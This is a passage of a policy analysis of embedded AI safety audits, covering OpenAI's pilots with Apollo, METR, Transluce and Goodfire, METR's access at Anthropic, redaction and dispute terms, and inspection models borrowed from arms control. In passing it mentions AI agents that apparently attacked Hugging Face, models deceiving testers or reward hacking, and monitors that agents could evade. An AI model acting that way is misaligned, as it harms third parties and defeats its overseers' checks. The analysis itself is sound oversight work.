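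OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the first assessment is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The largest run is still a reasonable place to start, since a fault there could affect OpenAI's most capable models. But a clean result for that run would be only weak evidence about OpenAI's other runs.

**Transluce** will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend). Its staff will be on site for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms more fully than the other announcements. The team will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw reasoning text. It may review selected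 evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests, and safety-case documentation, which sets out OpenAI's argument that a model is safe enough. It can also run some of its own tools and tests on the models. Transluce can ask for anything else it wants, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

**Goodfire** will put interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Only three of the four pilots are really audits. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but its job is to help engineers fix them, whereas an auditor tells the public whether the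 company was right about them.

### The terms side by side

The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR to OpenAI's four pilots. "Not reported" means the announcements and press reports cited here don't give the term.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
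| People | Six | Six | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Models | Roughly as for risk-assessment teams; architecture excluded | Selected public and unreleased models; checkpoints | Sampled checkpoints from one training run | A handful, at least one internal-only | "Deep access" to internal models |
| Records | Internal systems, except customer data and privileged material | Relevant code, training data, test results, flagged behaviour | Rollouts and monitoring records from that run | Selected evaluations, transcripts, safety-case documents | Model internals during training |
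| Staff conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved list; Apollo may suggest names | None in the listed access | Researchers whom OpenAI provides for context | Not reported |
| Internal messages | Not reported separately | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Vetting of auditors | Anthropic's criteria: expertise and independence, including no equity in the company | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI approves each person | Not reported |
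| Payment | None | Not reported | None | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
| Further requests | Not reported | May ask for staff not on the list | Second assessment awaits agreement on scope | OpenAI decides; Transluce may publish refusals | Not reported |
| Disputes | METR may question redactions in public | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | Contact person, executives, then board committee | OpenAI's general protocol |

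The entries on METR's payment are based on its general policy, described in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR accepts no money for its risk assessments, but companies provide access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. This free use has value, and METR could hardly do the assessments without it.

### Approved people on both sides

Before the pilot begins, OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce embeds, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for the whole programme also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods (usually a wait before someone may move between an auditor and a developer). The companies worry that evaluators working inside one laboratory could carry its secrets to a rival. This worry is reasonable, because rivals like to hire auditors who understand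 frontier models.

But a developer could use the same power to keep out a critic. Transluce's three grounds for refusal help prevent this, because an objection to someone's published opinions doesn't obviously fit any of them. The developer could still cite "confidentiality", though, to exclude a researcher who has been outspoken about a previous project. An auditor might therefore want the refusal and its ground in writing.

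The developer also decides which of its employees an auditor may question. In Apollo's case, OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who wasn't selected approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report.

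This rule matters most for an employee with bad news. Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list thinks that a monitor misses an important group of agents, and that her manager has ignored her. She can tell an Apollo researcher that she wants to talk, but OpenAI will learn of it before she can explain why. OpenAI has some reason to control these conversations, since staff could reveal secrets unrelated to safety. But employees are most likely to use an informal channel when they don't want the company to know.

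OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also has a process for confirming things assessors have learned informally, because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. But assessors can ask for more people only if they know whom to ask for. In most companies the easiest way to find out is to read the internal messages, and none of the four assessors can do that, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she told NPR, referring to the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. Without the messages, assessors have more trouble identifying people missing from the list, and the list limits how much they can learn from interviews instead.

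Von Arx also said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. That fits the extracts from OpenAI's announcement, which list "researchers who can provide context" for Apollo and Transluce but no staff for METR. OpenAI's general description of the programme, however, includes discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work where an evaluation needs them.

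On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's terms fall well short of that. Anthropic's encouragement to share comes closer, although Anthropic could withdraw it more easily than a written right to a private interview.

### The dispute procedure

Transluce has published the process for handling disagreements with OpenAI over access, redactions and other conditions. Such a disagreement could arise if Transluce's team, while reading the evaluations OpenAI selected, found a reference to another deception test that OpenAI had not included.

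Transluce asks to see the test, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. If OpenAI declines, Transluce first raises the matter with its point of contact there. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also take its concerns to the Committee directly, so executives can't block them.

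If Transluce still doesn't get the test, it can disclose this in its public report, which will state what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The Committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

Being able to complain to the Committee is better than having only a contact person, since the Committee doesn't have to defend a decision it didn't make. But the Committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and OpenAI still makes the final decision on access. Transluce doesn't mention any outside arbitrator, or any power of the Committee to order the company to hand something over.

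The short schedule also works in the company's favour. The six-week pilot runs from early December to mid-January, including the winter holidays. If a dispute took two weeks to go from the contact person to the Committee, it would use up a third of the pilot, even if Transluce won. An auditor should therefore make its important requests in the first few days, before it knows the material well enough to be sure which requests are important. Transluce's summary gives no deadline for OpenAI's answer, and having one might help the auditor more than another level of appeal.

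OpenAI lists oversight and dispute resolution among its protocols for the whole programme, so the other three assessors presumably have a similar way to escalate disputes. Reuters describes METR's right to publicly question Anthropic's redactions, but no comparable process for escalating disputes over access. METR should need such a process less often, since it doesn't have to ask for each document, but would need it badly if Anthropic decided that an important set of files fell into an excluded category.

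### Whether OpenAI's terms amount to "employee-level" access

Transluce says that working inside OpenAI for its pilot will give it information that outside evaluators haven't generally had, but that this access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

Three recently dismissed OpenAI safety researchers go further and see the programme as a retreat from what Sam Altman promised in September. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week he left. In a statement that thezvi quotes, he says he asked colleagues why those negotiations were happening, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

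These critics are not neutral, because the three researchers lost their jobs at OpenAI and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the main facts they rely on come from announcements by the assessors and OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher doing similar work doesn't need the company's permission to talk to a colleague about a model, and doesn't lose access to internal messages.

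The pilots also cover only part of what Amodei proposed and Altman said OpenAI would match. They concentrate on the alignment of models and training, and nobody has a general brief to compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct. The complaint by thezvi that the pilots include no check on whether OpenAI follows its own practices is slightly too harsh, because Apollo's claim about internal use concerns what happened inside the company, and METR's second assessment would test a safeguard the company depends on.

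None of the four has a standing right to investigate incidents, although METR had asked to analyse them. The omission looks worse beside a lawsuit that California filed in the week of the announcement, in which Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Apollo might find some of them while testing its claim about internal use, and METR might find others if they happened in the training run it is studying, but neither pilot would let an auditor review all 80 and say whether the allegation is right. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR may publish findings on incidents and practices as well as on risks.

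In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and to help establish best practice across the industry. OpenAI also told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations.

OpenAI is partly right about the lack of standards. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody has settled how evaluators' access, reporting and funding should work. Yet Anthropic gave METR much wider access under the same uncertainty. Draft standards also exist, including AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its conditions. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a design in which evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026)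 reported that OpenAI itself had by then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. "Employee-like" doesn't need an industry standard, because a company can compare an auditor's access with that of its own employees.

The argument that these are pilots is stronger. In the summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, whereas Apollo will send six people for four months. Six weeks is also longer than any pre-release test that Charnock and colleagues could find in January. METR has the best terms that Anthropic offers, so it would be unfair to compare all four of OpenAI's assessors with it. SecureBio has a narrower task at Anthropic and can't publish without permission. A developer that has never had outsiders working among its staff may reasonably want to learn how to protect its secrets before it gives them more access.

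Apollo seems to have accepted this reasoning. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, Apollo announced a pilot with much less access and described it as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

The clearest plan for following up the pilots is Transluce's, for a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and include deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests and information on how the results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce and OpenAI both intend to do this but have not finalised the details. OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's pledge. This is a bad sign, because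 the Accord requires much less than the pledge. A company that judged itself by the Accord could stop after four pilots and say it had met its commitments.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet given anyone employee-level access. It is too early to say that the company has abandoned the promise, since Altman set no date. If the 2027 assessments still come with approved lists of employees and no access to internal messages, pilot status will no longer do much to explain those limits.

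### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta also gave METR access to internal material in the exercise that led to its Frontier Risk Report. Each participating company let METR study its most capable internal models, which the public couldn't use, and read their raw reasoning text. This access was limited to a fixed one-month period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

xAI didn't take part in that exercise, although it has given METR access and tokens for other evaluations. All three companies have since signed the White House Accord, but its auditor clause doesn't oblige them to let anyone work on their premises.

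## Who decides what the auditor publishes

An auditor can learn a lot about a developer without the public learning any of it. Suppose METR found that Anthropic's monitors often missed a dangerous kind of agent, but was allowed to tell only Anthropic. Anthropic might fix the monitors, but a government deciding whether to restrict the model would know only that an audit had taken place. Anthropic could also advertise that it had been audited, whatever METR had found.

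Developers have secrets worth protecting, but a person with knowledge of the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an auditor needs to judge a model's risk. A training method that doubled the pace of progress, for example, would be important evidence about how soon dangerous models could arrive, but it would also help a rival build one. Customer data is an easier case, because readers can usually understand a finding without it.

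### How developers control a report

Prior approval gives the developer the most control, because the auditor can publish nothing until the company agrees. Anthropic has this right over SecureBio's work. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with the company. New evaluators may well misread the data, but the company could correct their mistakes by commenting. Approval power also lets it block reports that are accurate but embarrassing.

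A confidentiality clause can have much the same effect. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, the auditor needs permission to publish almost anything it learned inside the company.

With advance review, the developer reads the report and comments on it before publication. METR gave the companies in its Frontier Risk Report a notice period, during which it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they had supplied. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two groups told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Still, changes in emphasis matter when most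 people read only the summary.

Review before publication also takes time. The reported terms of the 2026 agreements include no fixed waiting period, but METR and Redwood finished assessing OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August and published on 22 October, ten weeks later. Some delay is sensible when a report describes security flaws, since attackers could exploit them before the company fixes them. But the delay also means that readers learn about a system the company has since changed.

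That review had the tightest publication terms of any 2026 audit whose terms are known, apart from those that need prior approval. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the auditors could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected greater transparency in future.

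Redaction rights vary widely. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under the agreement of 15 October, METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the categories as narrow and defined in advance, and reports that Anthropic's staff are not allowed to share material in them. That would explain why some accounts treat the categories as limits on access and others as limits on publication. With a list like this, METR can dispute a redaction by arguing that the passage doesn't fall into any category.

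If a developer may redact anything non-public, the auditor has little basis for objecting to a redaction, because the purpose of access is to find non-public information. Anthropic had this right over METR's November assessment. OpenAI has nearly the same right over Transluce's report. It will receive the report before release and can "request redactions" of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce describes this as a restriction on its editorial control, but the word "request" leaves it unclear whether Transluce could refuse. Disputes go through the escalation process described in the previous section.

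Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived testers in a way OpenAI's alignment tests had missed, it could report only on how the tests performed with released models. The public might then read a fairly reassuring report about the tests while OpenAI's most worrying example stayed private. Transluce could say that the restriction had meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it couldn't say what it had found.

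OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee would still receive the full version. This protects against executives who want to keep findings from the board. It may be the most useful protection Transluce has for findings about internal models, although it doesn't inform the public.

Attestation covers claims an auditor hears but can't prove, such as an engineer's remark to Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. If OpenAI formally confirms the remark, it becomes better evidence because it is then the company's official statement. But OpenAI decides whether to confirm it, and has the least reason to when the remark is damaging and Apollo can't easily find a log that proves it.

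| Audit | What the developer can keep out | What the auditor can say about the gaps | Who receives the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic, from 15 October | Material in listed categories | METR can question redactions in public | Not reported |
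| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anything, since Anthropic must approve the report | Not reported | Not reported |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive material within it | Could not independently disclose redactions | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, all results on internal-only models | What it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions | Safety and Security Committee |
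| Apollo at OpenAI | Staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't otherwise establish | Whether OpenAI made major redactions, under OpenAI's standard practice | Not reported |

### The dispute over editorial control

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, and were still doing so as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, one person said, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have evolved.

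One of the sources said the measures under discussion to stop evaluators from taking secrets to rivals included having employees observe embedded teams at work and preventing evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. These measures could protect companies against that kind of leak without giving them control over the text of a report. But an evaluator could still publish a secret by mistake, and to prevent that, a developer needs to see the draft.

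Anthropic replied that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to previous evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

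These replies do not refute much of the story. Anthropic denied that the description fitted "all" its discussions, so it may have fitted some, and the company kept the right to approve reports by newcomers. OpenAI can weaken a finding without approving the whole report if it can remove the evidence for that finding. But the story relies on a few unnamed people describing a negotiation, and a company may open by demanding more than it expects to get. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR could publish without approval, which fits the reported change. Reuters did not report a similar change at OpenAI.

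### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what a redaction right can do. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and whether any bottleneck was likely to stop progress from speeding up further. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

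METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It saw data including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, measures of algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to METR's summary, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, on topics agreed with Anthropic beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive subjects. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data because it considered the data too sensitive.

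METR's main conclusion was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

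METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it wasn't confident in this finding.

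METR then submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. According to thezvi, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic also cut most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

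Readers did get some weaker evidence. In informal polls on Slack, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The public still can't read most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

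The missing evidence matters because some of Anthropic's commitments depend on how much AI speeds up its research. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before that point, it plans to protect its models better against theft and to monitor all activity in its AI development. Anthropic wrote in its risk report of August that it thought its models were still short of the threshold. If it is now moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on the simplest arithmetic AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times, just short of the threshold. With the same 80% share, Anthropic would reach the threshold at 2.25 times its old pace, which is well within the range METR considers plausible. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.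 To check, an outsider would need the reasoning that Anthropic removed.

### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, answered the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger that worried METR. He said that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, many of which matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

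The roadmap argument is convincing for some of the material. A table showing which research methods had produced the largest gains would be valuable to any rival, and nobody could take it back after publication. The argument is weaker for evidence such as headcount or total spending on agents, which would be much less useful to a rival trying to copy Anthropic's progress. Because Anthropic removed METR's detailed description of the data, outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was of each kind. Anthropic also gains commercially from secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledged, so it has both safety and commercial reasons for the same redactions.

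Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its right to redact to hide bad news. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also wrote that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. Anthropic had the same right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR says it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This is fairly strong evidence that METR could criticise Anthropic. The main finding of the longer assessment was a weaker test of that, because Anthropic was preparing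 to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also published results on three recent unreleased models under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to thezvi, these internal models make it hard to maintain that progress made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone could still argue from the public models alone. Under a ban like Transluce's, METR would have had to omit those results, and the public would have lost the clearest evidence it got. Codenames and benchmark scores may often be a reasonable compromise, since they show how capable a model is but very little about how to build it.

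McCandlish said that this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. It is hard to say whether the terms of 15 October would have produced a more open report. Most of the data METR lists isn't obviously customer data, legally privileged or a detail of model architecture, so if Anthropic could remove only those categories, it would have had to leave much more in. But CNA introduces them with "such as", so the list may be incomplete, and adding information that could help competitors would allow nearly all the same cuts. Amodei's promise doesn't settle the matter either, because an auditor can publish its "key findings" without editorial control even if the company removes the evidence for them.

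### What a reader can learn from a refusal

METR could at least tell the public how much was missing. This right, disclosure of limits, lets an auditor say what it asked for, what the developer refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. If an auditor writes that it requested the logs of internal use for June and the developer declined, readers learn that the auditor thought those logs mattered and that its conclusions don't take them into account. Journalists, legislators and later auditors also know to ask for them. If three other developers gave their auditors the same kind of logs, the developer will find it harder to say that nobody could reasonably share them.

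Readers still don't know what is in the June logs. The developer may be hiding an incident, or its lawyers may refuse every such request. It also matters whether the developer withheld the evidence from the auditor or only from the report. If the auditor read the logs, its conclusions would reflect them and readers would have to trust its judgement, but if it never saw them, readers would have no outside judgement to rely on. Both happened at Anthropic, where METR saw most of the evidence it couldn't publish but never received some of the most sensitive data.

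Readers who could see the redacted evidence might become less certain about the doubling rather than more alarmed. On thezvi's reading, METR implies that there is a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. That may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative than what remained. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

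A disclosure's usefulness to readers depends on what it covers. After METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none had affected the conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could compare what the public would read with what Anthropic had cut. In both cases, readers had a specific reason not to worry much about the missing text. If a report doesn't mention redactions, readers need to know whether the auditor was free to mention them. METR and Redwood were not free to do so in their review of OpenAI's monitoring, so the absence of a redaction notice there would not have shown that nothing had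 been removed.

Disclosure also can't fully capture what auditors choose to leave out. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its judgement, including by giving it a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR and Redwood similarly admitted that, in the Hugging Face report, they worried that harsh treatment would deter developers from inviting auditors in after serious incidents. Both deserve credit for saying so, and METR stood by its conclusions. But a reader can't tell what the auditors left out, and neither can a board committee that receives the "unredacted" version, because the auditors never wrote it down.

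### The reporting rules that auditors propose

On 14 October, METR set out an approach to risk assessment under which the auditor may disclose whether the developer used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what the developer removed. METR applied both rules in November. It also has a more demanding aim, transparency about the evidence, which would let outsiders examine the evidence themselves, compare it with other sources and reach their own conclusions. By METR's own account, its November assessment did not achieve this, and the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

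The approach accompanies a proposal for what developers should help METR investigate and share in three areas, which METR calls alignment, control and AI R&D acceleration. For alignment, auditors would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. For control, they would ask whether internal agents could cause serious harm undetected. Findings about incidents should be easier to publish than findings about acceleration, since an auditor can usually describe what an agent did wrong without explaining how the company trained it. Findings about control are harder to publish, because an accurate account of what a monitor misses could help an attacker evade it, or a future model that reads the account.

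Transluce's final report on OpenAI will include a list of requests and refusals and describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. A developer has a weak case for redacting a description of working conditions, since it contains no secrets about the developer's models, although OpenAI has classed the terms of some earlier testing contracts as confidential. With a common standard, readers could also compare audits without interpreting each auditor's own description. But an auditor that documents poor conditions may still have to work under them. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, have signed a public letter that goes further, calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

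METR followed both of its redaction rules in November, but outsiders still couldn't check how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Even with better notices, someone independent of both METR and Anthropic would have had to read the full hundred pages to check this. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that would do this kind of review for AAL-3 audits. For now, thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

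## How visits and inspections are allocated

METR's November report drew on eleven weeks inside Anthropic, to which Anthropic had agreed. The right to publish findings helps an auditor little if no developer lets it in, or if it arrives after the important training run has ended. Any inspection scheme therefore has to settle who may request a visit, who picks the auditor, how many visits the host must accept, how much warning it gets and which sites or records it must open. Visits can follow a fixed schedule, come at random or be triggered by an event. These choices affect one another. A right to ten visits a year is much less useful if the host picks the dates, and an unannounced visit achieves little if the auditor can enter only the rooms the host has prepared.

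### Allocation by invitation

AI developers currently make most decisions about visits and inspections, separately for each auditor. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts and can heavily influence the timing and scope of the work. The 2026 assessments mostly fit that description, and their length and subject differed for each auditor.

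A developer can invite outside reviewers quickly. METR and Redwood began reviewing OpenAI's monitoring on 21 July, the day after OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and few public inspectorates could respond that fast. The developer can also choose reviewers who know the subject. But it can just as easily choose reviewers who are likely to be lenient, or invite them at a quiet time, and outsiders never hear about the invitations it didn't send. The Hugging Face incident gave nobody a right to visit, so OpenAI could have investigated alone.

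Stein and colleagues distinguish between audits by public bodies, by auditors a public body appoints, by auditors the company selects, and by the company's internal auditors. Outside auditors want to be hired again, which gives those selected by the company a reason to be lenient and those appointed by a public body a reason to do good work. These types are idealised, and Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting.

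### Letting someone else choose the auditor

Several bodies can share an audit. Stein and colleagues divide the work into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In the cybersecurity of US nuclear power plants, public bodies and the companies' internal auditors both collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it. A government agency could similarly judge evidence that METR or Apollo had collected inside a developer, and would then need to employ fewer specialists.

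In the nine industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, where claims were expensive to verify, and where a few firms dominated the market. Frontier AI seems to share many of these conditions. However, the comparison describes how governments have arranged auditing and doesn't measure which arrangements worked.

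There is better evidence that the choice of auditor matters. Stein and colleagues cite a field experiment on auditor independence by Esther Duflo and co-workers (2013) in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

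Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors, with different tiers and specialties, and using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. An accredited pool keeps out incompetent auditors, but if the developer still picks from it, a single lenient member could get most of the work.

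Auditors would be more independent if a public body assigned them by lot or in rotation than if developers chose them from an accredited pool. The main difficulty is that the field is small. A simple lottery might send virologists to examine a reinforcement learning run, so auditors would have to be drawn by specialty, and some specialties may have only two or three qualified groups. An assigned auditor might also have recently worked for the developer's closest rival. For now, letting developers choose from an accredited pool is easier to arrange.

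### Permanent presence

With resident examiners, a bank supervisor doesn't have to choose inspection dates. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept teams of examiners working at the largest banks all year. It employs the examiners, assigns them to banks and rotates them. Because they are always there, a bank can't tidy up before an inspection, and examiners who know the staff and systems may notice a problem while it is still small. But examiners who work beside bankers for years may start to think like them. Rotation reduces this risk but sacrifices some of the knowledge they have built up.

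METR's staff are at Anthropic continuously too, but no supervisor can send a replacement. Even a permanent team must choose what to examine. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell describes security audits of large organisations where two auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to reach. He calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He proposes judging Anthropic by whether it admits more embedded staff as its models become more capable. This test is sensible, but a larger team would be no more independent if Anthropic still chose it.

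### Visits that follow an event

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically study things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and return after a major release or a serious incident. Software would continuously check whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour of the public model. Each finding would expire once the assumptions behind it stopped being true, so a company couldn't keep advertising an audit of a model it had since replaced.

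When an event triggers a visit, someone has to decide whether the event has happened. If the trigger is an incident, a developer can avoid the visit by failing to notice the incident or by classing it as minor. Capability thresholds can also be disputed. People already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research, so a visit tied to that threshold could be delayed while they argue. There would be less to dispute if the trigger were a release date or a training run above a stated amount of computing power, but a visit at release would come too late for risks that arise inside the company before then.

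START I, the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, had a trigger for inspections that was harder to dispute. After an exercise in which one side dispersed its mobile missiles from their bases, the other could inspect some of those bases, chosen at random so that the host couldn't predict which ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, it could choose up to 40% of the bases involved, with at least one for each type of mobile missile. If a missile was hidden at one of the bases, inspectors would usually have had about a 40% chance of choosing that base.

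### New START: a fixed number of visits to listed sites

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, gave each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for land-based missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. According to an article-by-article analysis hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, inspectors there checked the number and type of weapons against the other side's declaration and confirmed that the site held no undeclared items. They could also choose one missile and count its warheads (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2017). The host didn't know which missile they would choose, so putting more warheads than declared on any missile risked detection.

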